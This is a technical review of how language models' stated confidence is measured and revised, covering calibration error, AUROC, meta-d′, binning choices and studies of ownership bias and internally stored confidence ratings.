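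An ideal forecaster's confidence should not change when she merely thinks about what a review might turn up, because it already takes those possibilities into account. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) argues that if such thinking does give her a reason to change, her original figures were faulty or incomplete. This assumes that she has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. A language model that has not yet solved a mathematics problem does not meet this assumption, and solving the problem can reasonably change its confidence without any new facts. The rule against predictable drift still makes sense for such a model, because it covers only changes the model could have foreseen.

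He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the condition into a test that needs no right answers. They fit a straight line through many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

If updates are unpredictable, the slope β₁ is 0. A positive slope, called entrenchment, means that beliefs that start high tend to rise more than beliefs that start low. Beliefs move back towards the middle when the slope is negative. The test covered six models, which reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, and averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts 50 points higher gains an extra 5 points at each step. In forecasting, set-ups with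 larger slopes tended to have worse Brier scores.

The result does not transfer directly to a model's confidence before answering and after review. He et al. had a separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and score the belief it expressed, instead of asking the models for their confidence. The beliefs were also about the questions themselves, such as whether an event would happen, not about whether the model's own answer was right.

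Random error in the figures also distorts the test. If a model's first figure is too high by chance, its next one will probably be lower, and the fitted slope will be negative even for an ideal forecaster. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated ideal reasoner. Its slope should have been 0, but with noise added to its reported beliefs it was −0.035, about the same size as the average slope He and colleagues found for forecasting but with the opposite sign. Such independent errors would have lowered He and colleagues' slopes, so they are unlikely to explain the positive ones.

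The biochemistry study removes the distortion by using the belief before each one in the series, whose error is unrelated to the errors in later beliefs, and gets a slope of 0.002. Kale's procedure can't use this correction because it gives only two figures per question. A researcher could instead ask twice, in separate prompts, for the model's confidence before it answers, then use one reading to predict the revision and the other to measure it.

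### Four invented models

In an invented example, four models each answer 20 questions and get 10 right. The table gives their confidence and their scores after review.

| Model | Confidence before | Confidence after review | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Mean absolute revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all | 90% on all | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B | 50% on all | 90% on 5 right and 5 wrong, 10% on the other 10 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 40 points |
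| C | 50% on all | 90% on the right, 10% on the wrong | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 40 points |
| D | 99% on the right, 90% on the wrong | the same as before | 0.455 | 1 | 0.405 | 0 |

Every model has a mean signed revision of 0, because A and D make no revisions and the upward revisions in B and C cancel the downward ones. Before the review, B and C both have an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25.

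After the review, A and B have the same ECE, AUROC and Brier score, so these scores alone don't show that A never changed its confidence while B changed it on every question. The review turned B from perfectly calibrated to badly calibrated without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A was just as badly calibrated from the start.

B and C have the same absolute revision and the same drift, but C's review was excellent and B's was worthless. Both satisfy the condition of no predictable drift, because all their figures start at 50% and still average 50% after the review.

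A and D never revise and have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. A's score of 0.41 is the sum of 0.16 for reliability and 0.25 for uncertainty, because its resolution is zero. D's reliability error is much larger, at 0.405, but its resolution of 0.25 cancels the uncertainty. D also has the worst ECE of the four, even though its 90% answers are always wrong and its 99% answers are always right. Anyone who noticed this pattern could use D's confidence to tell every right answer from every wrong one. Resolution measures how well confidence can be used in this way. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that it equals the variance of the confidence figures after each has been replaced by the share of right answers at that figure.

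D would still mislead a user who doesn't know about this pattern, because it gives 90% confidence to ten wrong answers. AUROC doesn't measure this error, so D gets the same perfect score as C.

### Why revision has to be split by correctness

The researcher needs the grades to tell B from C. C's confidence rose by 40 points on right answers and fell by 40 on wrong ones. B's average revision was 0 for both groups, because it raised its confidence on half the answers in each group and lowered it on the other half.

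A more elaborate test without grades also fails to separate models B and C. The biochemistry study uses a result from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, who showed that an ideal reasoner's average squared revision should equal the average fall in her uncertainty. For a right-or-wrong question, uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is confidence. For both B and C, it falls from 0.25 at 50% confidence to 0.09 at 90% or 10%, a drop of 0.16. Their squared revision is 0.4², also 0.16, so both models pass, although B's revisions are unrelated to the truth. Comparing a model's confidence figures only with each other can show that they are inconsistent, but not that they match how often the model is right.

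Hart and Rinott (2022) explain in *Posterior Probabilities* that an ideal reasoner's belief in a claim stays level on average over all cases, but rises on average when the claim is true and falls on average when it is false. If the claim is "this answer is right", an informative review should, on average, raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones.

If a perfectly calibrated reviewer made the same changes as the invented models B and C, moving ten answers from 50% to 90% and ten from 50% to 10%, then on average nine of the answers at 90% and one of the answers at 10% would be right. Her confidence would rise by an average of 32 points on the ten right answers, to 82%, and fall by an average of 32 points on the ten wrong ones, to 18%. C's shift of 40 points each way exceeds this expected change because C sorted the answers perfectly, while B's shift of 0 is far below it.

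A model can reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer. Hart and Rinott show that when there are more than two possibilities, evidence can raise an ideal reasoner's belief in one of the false ones. For example, a model choosing between Canberra, Sydney and Wellington might realise that Wellington is in New Zealand. Its confidence in both Canberra and Sydney should then rise. The split therefore needs many questions, and a few rises on wrong answers don't prove that a review was bad.

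Subtracting the average revision on wrong answers from the average revision on right ones shows how much the review widened the gap between a model's confidence when right and its confidence when wrong. The gap widened by 80 points for C and did not change for the other three models. D had no room to improve because its self-monitoring was already perfect before the review. Interpreting the revision scores therefore also requires the scores from before the review.

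### Bins

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines ECE without bins, as the average gap between each confidence level and the true rate of right answers at that level. Nobody can observe the true rate at a single level such as 83%, so researchers estimate it by pooling answers with similar confidence into bins. Pooling can hide errors in opposite directions. If a single bin held all 20 of B's answers after review, their average confidence and accuracy would both be 50%, and the ECE would be 0 instead of 0.40.

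ECE can also depend on which edge each bin includes. With ten bins of equal width, if each bin includes its upper edge, 90% and 99% fall in separate bins and D's ECE is 0.455. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, 90% and 99% share a bin and the ECE is 0.445.

The choice of bins changes ECE more in real data. Dai and Wang calculated ECE in several ways from the same answers to multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, ECE was 0.115 with 10 bins, 0.132 with 15 and 0.145 with 20. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width and 0.051 with 10 bins holding equal numbers of answers. A difference of 0.03 between two papers may therefore come from the bins alone. Part of the rise with more bins is unavoidable, because splitting a bin in two can never lower ECE.

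*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts an equal number of answers in each bin, because bins with only a few answers make the estimate of calibration error erratic. It sets the number of bins by a formula based on the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from the least confident bin to the most confident. This suits models with reasonable self-monitoring but may fail for others. Suppose that six of B's ten answers at 10% confidence had been right, and only four of its ten at 90%. With two bins, accuracy would fall as confidence rose, so ECESweep would use just one. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin would both be 50%, giving an ECE of 0 even though they differ by 50 points in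 each group.

*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict correctness from the model's confidence. For a measure based on absolute gaps, such as ECE, the classifier only has to identify whether each confidence figure is too high or too low, without estimating accuracy exactly.

### Few questions

With few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model will appear to have a calibration error. If a model gives 50% confidence on 20 questions and has exactly a 50% chance of getting each one right, it usually won't get exactly 10 right, and its ECE will average about 0.09. With 500 questions, the average falls to about 0.02. Spreading the same questions over more bins increases this apparent error, since each bin then has fewer answers.

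C's ECE of 0.10 is weak evidence of any fault. Even if its probabilities of 90% and 10% were perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all ten answers at 90% would be right and all ten at 10% wrong. A's error is much too large to be due to chance, because a model with a real 90% chance of being right on each of 20 questions would almost never get only 10 right.

It helps to report a margin of error with the Brier score, which *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates as the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by the square root of the number of answers. When two sets of scores cover the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does for pairs of models. For each question, it subtracts one model's squared error from the other's. It then averages the differences and redraws the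 questions at random 10,000 times to see how much the average varies. Taking the differences removes variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The same method would work for one model before and after a review, and would be a more sensitive test than checking whether two separate margins overlap.

### Confidence heaped on round numbers

Models give a few round figures most of the time, which makes the choice of bins matter more. With 10 equal-width bins that include their upper edges, 95% and 100% share a bin. With 20, they fall in separate bins, so a large share of the answers can change bins together. Bins with equal numbers of answers can split up answers that have the same confidence. GPT-5.2 gave 95% in about 42% of its replies, so ten such bins would have to divide those replies arbitrarily among at least five of them. When a model uses only a handful of figures,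 the simplest solution is to give each common figure its own bin.

Heaping also limits AUROC, which counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half. Dai and Wang's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply that it gave a confidence of 100 to roughly 70% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Even if its lower confidence scores had ranked the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have reached 0.65 on any of their three datasets. Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79, so either at least one of these published figures is wrong or they calculated AUROC in some other way.

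Some apparent revision is only noise. If each of a model's figures varies randomly around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 5 points, its mean absolute revision will be nearly 6 points even though its judgement never changed.

### Models that never reconsider

A model can be perfectly consistent by repeating its first confidence estimate. A and D both have a mean absolute revision of 0 and no predictable drift, but the revision scores can't show whether either model checked its answers. Calibration can't show this either. A model that got half of the 20 questions right and gave 50% on every one, both before answering and after review, would have an ECE of 0 and no revision. Only its AUROC of 0.5 would show that its confidence carried no information about which answers were right.

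## Why overconfidence and poor self-monitoring are different failures

Psychologists distinguish between bias and sensitivity in a person's confidence. Bias is the overall level of confidence compared with accuracy, so overconfidence and underconfidence are biases in opposite directions. Sensitivity is another term for self-monitoring. In the worked example, models A and D had a similar bias, but D had perfect sensitivity and A had none.

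The two failures harm users in different ways. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, while a score without sensitivity gives them no information.

### Judging self-monitoring against task ability

AUROC, the usual measure of self-monitoring, tends to rise when a task gets easier, even if the model is no better at judging itself. Servajean and Servajean explain this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of things apart.

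Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the theory, each sentence produces some amount of evidence, which is a point on a line. Positive sentences tend to fall further to the right and negative ones further to the left, each in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence lies to the right of a cut-off, the criterion. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures ability at the task itself:

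d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give positions of about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

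Confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. When d′ is small, most of the evidence lies close to the criterion whether the answer is right or wrong, so even an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence, cannot separate right answers from wrong ones well. If the criterion is midway between the curves, an ideal observer's AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% of answers right), 0.80 when d′ is 2 (84% right) and 0.90 when d′ is 3 (93% right). An AUROC of 0.66 can therefore reflect perfect self-monitoring on a hard task.

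Meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings, corrects for this. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ shows how much of the available information those ratings use, with a ratio of 1 meaning all of it. For example, a model with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d′ of about 2 and a ratio of 0.67. Another model with a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has a ratio of 1, so its confidence ratings use a larger share of the available information despite its lower AUROC.

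The ratio can exceed 1 if new information arrives between the answer and the confidence rating, for example during a review. In principle it doesn't depend on bias or task ability, but Servajean and Servajean cite recent work showing that it isn't completely independent of them.

One study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings reflected much but not all of the available information.

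For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks and closely followed d′, while the ratio did not differ significantly. Someone who saw only the AUROCs would have concluded that these models monitor themselves better on some tasks than on others. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC when telling speech from writing than DeepSeek had when judging sentiment.

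The same problem affects Kale's results. A difference between a model's AUROCs on trivia and mathematics may only reflect how hard the two sets of questions were. The AUROCs before and after a review can still be compared because both refer to the same answers, so task ability is the same.

Servajean and Servajean also show that a model's bias in choosing between two answers (its criterion) can be easy to shift. When a sentence in the prompt warned that one answer would carry a high risk, the models usually required more evidence before giving it. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell the two kinds of sentence apart, changed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

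### Questions without two fixed answers

Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers. An open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no second option, so there is no d′ to compare meta-d′ with. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options instead. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this fails because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same counts of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 however good or bad the self-monitoring is. An earlier version of the paper used this ratio, but Cacioli later found that it mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones.

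The replacement measures how much confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct before seeing the model's confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The score is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it shows exactly which answers are right. Suppose a model is right half the time, so H is 1 bit, and it gives high confidence to half its answers and low confidence to the rest. If 75% of the high-confidence answers and 25% of the low-confidence answers are right, the score is 0.19. With 90% and 10%, it is 0.53.

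The measure doesn't assume bell curves and works with any number of possible answers. But it ignores direction, so a model that was always less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones would also score 1. Cacioli therefore checked whether accuracy rose with confidence, and it did for every model on both sets of questions.

In the study, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, not a number the model stated. The table shows the results at temperature 1.

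| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported that the least accurate model, then Mistral, had the most informative confidence and that the most accurate, Gemma, had the least. Cacioli withdrew this finding in July 2026 because the grading software often missed right answers inside longer sentences, and Mistral wrote long answers. The software missed 53% of the answers that human graders marked right for one model and 26% for another. Correcting the error raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA by 13 points and moved its confidence from most informative of the four models to third.

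On the corrected grades, Llama-3-8B-Base is the least accurate model, and its confidence is the most informative on TriviaQA. But four models are too few to establish a trend. Even if accuracy and informativeness were unrelated, a rank correlation as strong as the one on TriviaQA (−0.80) would occur a third of the time, and on Natural Questions the correlation is zero. The paper's summary also still describes Gemma as the least informative on both sets, although Mistral has the lowest score on Natural Questions in the paper's own table. Of the answers that the corrected grading rejects, 18% are right.

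Metacognitive information ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions, so its advantage here is a clearer justification. Other findings held after the correction, including that all four models' confidence was least informative in science and technology. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was for three of them.

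### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Anyone with a set of graded answers can correct a model's bias without changing the model. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, software can display 60% whenever the model gives 90%. Such a correction is order-preserving if it never reverses the order of two confidence levels. Model D's confidence figures from the worked example would become perfect if 99% were shown as 100% and 90% as 0%. For model A, the best correction would show 50% on every answer, which is well calibrated but doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

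AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a correction that preserves the ranking and creates no ties leaves it unchanged. Some methods, such as isotonic regression, merge neighbouring confidence levels. The resulting ties can change AUROC slightly, but these methods can't move a right answer above a wrong one that previously ranked higher. Changing the order that way takes new information about individual answers, for example from a reference source, a probe or training aimed at self-monitoring.

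In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a simulation to show that poor ranking is a problem even when calibration is excellent. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong. Right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped (AUROC 0.71). Isotonic regression then reduced the calibration error to about 0.014.

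A user who wants fewer errors can have the model abstain whenever its confidence is below some threshold. In the simulation, reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. That share was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95.

These percentages count errors as a share of all questions, including those the model abstains from. At the 5% target, the model answers about 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. A stricter target, limiting errors to 5% of the answers given, would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, according to the formulas behind the simulation. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves at very high confidence, so it isn't a prediction for any real model.

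The assumed AUROC is realistic for the models in the studies that Yona and colleagues review. Most of the values they found for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The average was 0.79 in one study of 30 combinations of model and task, and another study found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies. Many of these models are now old.

In Cacioli's data, abstention improved the accuracy of real models. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by metacognitive information, partly because more accurate models have less room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved 59% of its maximum possible gain, the largest share, compared with 55% for Llama-3-8B-Base and 47% for Gemma.

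Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never be able to separate truths from errors perfectly. Others argue that models encode whether a statement is true and that better probes will extract it. Kale's probes raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15 over stated confidence, which gives this view some support. Gains of that size would reduce the number of correct answers that models withhold when they abstain, but would not eliminate the problem. Yona and colleagues reply that probes often fail on new kinds of question, and that there may be no general signal of truth covering every obscure fact.

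Yona and colleagues propose that models keep giving doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. This keeps the correct answers that would be lost if models abstained. Models still need self-monitoring, because users can only act on a hedge if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Yona and colleagues accept that some confident errors would remain, and call them "honest mistakes".

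### Bias and self-monitoring in recent models

Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-monitoring in language models is generally weak to moderate. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, measures self-monitoring by what models do with their answers instead of by a confidence figure. The battery has 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model answers, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate for right ones.

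Five of the 20 models kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Four of these were Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another eight withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by at least 15 percentage points on average. The gap was 39 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it got every question right in four of the areas.

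DeepSeek R1 and the Gemini models have opposite biases, but neither pattern is good evidence about sensitivity. In the four areas where DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes, there were no wrong answers to compare. A model that keeps every answer may still be less sure of its wrong ones, but not unsure enough to withdraw them. Model D would probably keep all its answers and score zero, despite sorting them perfectly. A keep-or-withdraw choice reveals sensitivity only if the model's confidence falls on both sides of its threshold.

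On six questions with deliberately misleading options, 17 of the 20 models got every question wrong, yet kept and bet on all their answers.

Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and self-monitoring was 0.16, which suggests that they are nearly unrelated. Cacioli nevertheless describes the two rankings as "largely inverted". GLM-5, for instance, ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-monitoring. The paper also cites the other study's inverted ranking as support, but Cacioli later withdrew that finding.

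The profiles are also rough. Each model answered each question once, and moving the cut-offs by 5 points changes the classification of 9 or 10 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score ranged from 8 points in one area to 93 in another. Clinical psychologists check that responses to a questionnaire are valid before interpreting them. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) reports that neither this battery nor the other metacognition studies it lists did this with the models' responses.

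In the sixth area, the models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to adjust its behaviour to its uncertainty. But under these rules, a model should answer directly whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1, so its choice was usually sensible.

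*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) provides better evidence of a gap between monitoring and control. In most of the models tested, accuracy rose with self-reported confidence, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were less confident.

Good self-monitoring can also occur with underconfidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms pointed, with varying strength, to Alzheimer-type decline or to the effects of depression. Each description appeared in three prompt formats, giving 135 trials. In 27 trials, the evidence was deliberately balanced, so there was no right answer.

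On the other 108 trials, GPT-4.1-nano was right 93.5% of the time, but its average confidence was only 78.4%. Although its confidence was about 15 points too low, it still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.876. However, that AUROC is based on only seven wrong answers.

The model was underconfident overall but badly overconfident in one group of cases. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. This is a small sample, since the nine trials came from just three invented patients. Still, rescaling all the model's confidence figures upward to correct its overall underconfidence would have made it even more overconfident in these cases.

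GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the same 108 trials and gave an average confidence of 78.6%. It was underconfident by 21 points, but its AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. As models improve, measuring their self-monitoring requires harder questions. The models in these studies, including GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest, and the results may not hold for later models.

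### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

A model's confidence may reflect how hard a question is for anybody, rather than for that model in particular, and Kadavath and colleagues found only limited evidence against this. If so, a model could have an AUROC above 0.5 without any self-knowledge, and another model's confidence might predict the first model's mistakes just as well.

Moran and Whiting make this argument in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. "Individuated metacognition" is their term for a model's ability to judge which particular questions it can answer, in a way specific to that model and without trying the questions first. They tested 20 models on six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

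Moran and Whiting first looked for a shared scale of difficulty. If two models rank questions by difficulty in the same way and differ only in how readily they answer "yes, I can answer this", then in almost all their disagreements the readier model will answer yes and the other no. Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric factor analysis to estimate how many such scales underlie the models' answers. For factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, a single scale explained about 55% of the variation. The pattern was weaker for other knowledge questions. The mathematics and programming questions did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

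Even with a shared scale, models could have some private self-knowledge. To look for it, the study compared the models in pairs, testing whether model A did better than model B on questions that A predicted it could answer and B predicted it couldn't. The correlation, which would be 0 if there were no relationship, averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Both values were statistically significant but tiny.

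Even these small correlations could come from differences in overall ability. A weak model that predicts failure on every question and gets them all wrong will appear to monitor itself well when compared with a better model, even though its predictions don't depend on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every dataset except MATH, another set of mathematics problems.

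On MATH, the relationship came from pairs where only one model had been trained to reason step by step. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is reporting the result of an attempt.

Selected models also answered the same confidence question 20 times, and the share of yes replies was used to predict which questions each model would get right. In six of seven cases, the average judgement of all the models was a better predictor. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 using the group's judgement and 0.622 using its own. This suggests that the models lack self-knowledge, but averaging different models' judgements also cancels out their individual errors, so the group average could predict better even if each model had some self-knowledge.

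The shared scale is not very accurate either. On SQuAD, the correlation between how hard the models expected questions to be and how hard they turned out to be was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed or nearly all performed alike.

The design makes a small amount of self-knowledge hard to detect. Each model gave only one yes or no per question, which hides differences in how sure the models were. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, which leaves fewer differences between them that private knowledge could predict. The results are strong evidence that these judgements don't draw on much individual self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that they draw on none.

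Other studies find a small link between models' self-assessments and correctness even after accounting for difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), most of 12 models' self-ratings still helped predict which answers were right after controlling for outside ratings of difficulty, but each explained only about 1% of the variation or less. In Nazzal's study, confidence was about 5 points higher on right answers after controlling for the strength of the evidence. Neither control can capture everything that makes a question hard, so shared difficulty may also explain some of the remaining link.

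Moran and Whiting's own data suggest that the models' yes-or-no judgements leave out useful information. On three of the six sets, a simple classifier predicted correctness better than the model's repeated judgements did. It used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, including words such as "maybe" and "wait". Unlike the models, the classifier had learned from graded answers.

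The distinction matters most when someone has to choose between models. If two models' confidence reflects only a shared sense of which questions are hard, it can help a user decide which of one model's answers to check, but not which model is more likely to be right about a particular question. A system that sends each question to the most confident model may therefore gain little.

These tests did not ask models how confident they were in a finished answer. Reviewing a finished answer gives a model something specific to judge, but another model can judge the same answer. To find out whether the review draws on self-knowledge, a researcher could show the same questions and answers to a second model of similar ability and compare the two models' AUROCs. If the second model separates right from wrong answers equally well, the first model's success is better explained by its ability to check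 answers than by special knowledge of itself.

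## Why a review may repeat the first judgement

A review is useful only if it assesses the answer independently. When a model rereads its answer, it may repeat an assessment it made while answering, or rate the answer highly because the conversation presents it as the model's own. Agreement between the two confidence figures would then not be evidence that the first was right.

### The same answer in two places

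A chat model receives a conversation as text divided into turns, some marked as the user's and others as the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They placed an answer to an MMLU question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and in words from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

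All six open models tested gave higher confidence when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for words. It varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They note that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, since a sycophantic model would rate the user's answer higher.

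The bias appeared even for answers the model had not produced. On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn of a separate conversation, so at least three of the four were answers the model would not have chosen. The higher confidence therefore comes from how the conversation presents the answer, not from anything the model learned while working it out.

Rating every option also tests a model's self-consistency. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. If a model gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 60% in separate conversations, an observer can tell that at least one figure is too high without knowing the capital of Australia. In the study, the sums averaged roughly 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked, and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn.

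Like drift, this sum limits how well calibrated a model can be. It is more informative than drift because the overall accuracy is known in advance. One option in four is right, so confidence should average 25%. A sum of 315% means an average of 79%, which is 54 points too high, so the ECE must be at least 0.54. Even the lowest sum, 135%, means an average 9 points too high. A model whose confidences sum to 100% can still be poorly calibrated, because it could put 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others.

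Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26. But the models' confidence was so high that almost any reduction would have improved calibration. They measured the change with ECE and the Brier score, which don't show whether the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

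Seeing an earlier answer also makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to switch. It switched 13.1% of the time when the second prompt showed its first choice, and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. Some of the extra switching was random, because a model that can't see its first choice has to answer afresh. But showing the model its choice also raised its confidence in that choice, even though this gave it no new information about the city. The model never switched when it could see its choice and nothing in the prompt contradicted it.

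### A rating formed before anyone asks for it

A model might work out its confidence when asked, or it might form a rating as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating. Because a language model processes text from left to right, its activations at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the request that follows. If those activations shape the rating, the model has begun to form it before it processes the request.

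The first test was steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Here the pattern was the difference between the model's typical activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. Neither had any effect at the next token.

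They then swapped activations between questions. When they inserted the line-break activations from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

A third test traced where the model gets the rating. At the final colon, just before the rating, the researchers blocked the model from drawing directly on the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they instead blocked it from drawing on the line break, about 21% changed. This suggests that the model mostly retrieves a stored rating rather than examining the answer again.

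Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one. The evidence supports this caution, since blocking the line break left most ratings intact. With a longer prompt, blocking it made no difference, possibly because the information can travel through the many tokens in between.

These findings help explain why a review may change little. A model that rereads the same question and answer will tend to form the same assessment at the end of the answer. If it gives its confidence immediately after answering and again after silently rereading the answer, it may therefore be reporting one judgement twice.

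Retrieving a stored rating can't explain why a model's confidence before answering agrees with its confidence after review, because the rating doesn't exist until the model has answered. The agreement must have another source, such as how familiar the question looks. The experiments also didn't let the model reason between giving its answer and rating it, so a review that works through the problem again could still uncover something new.

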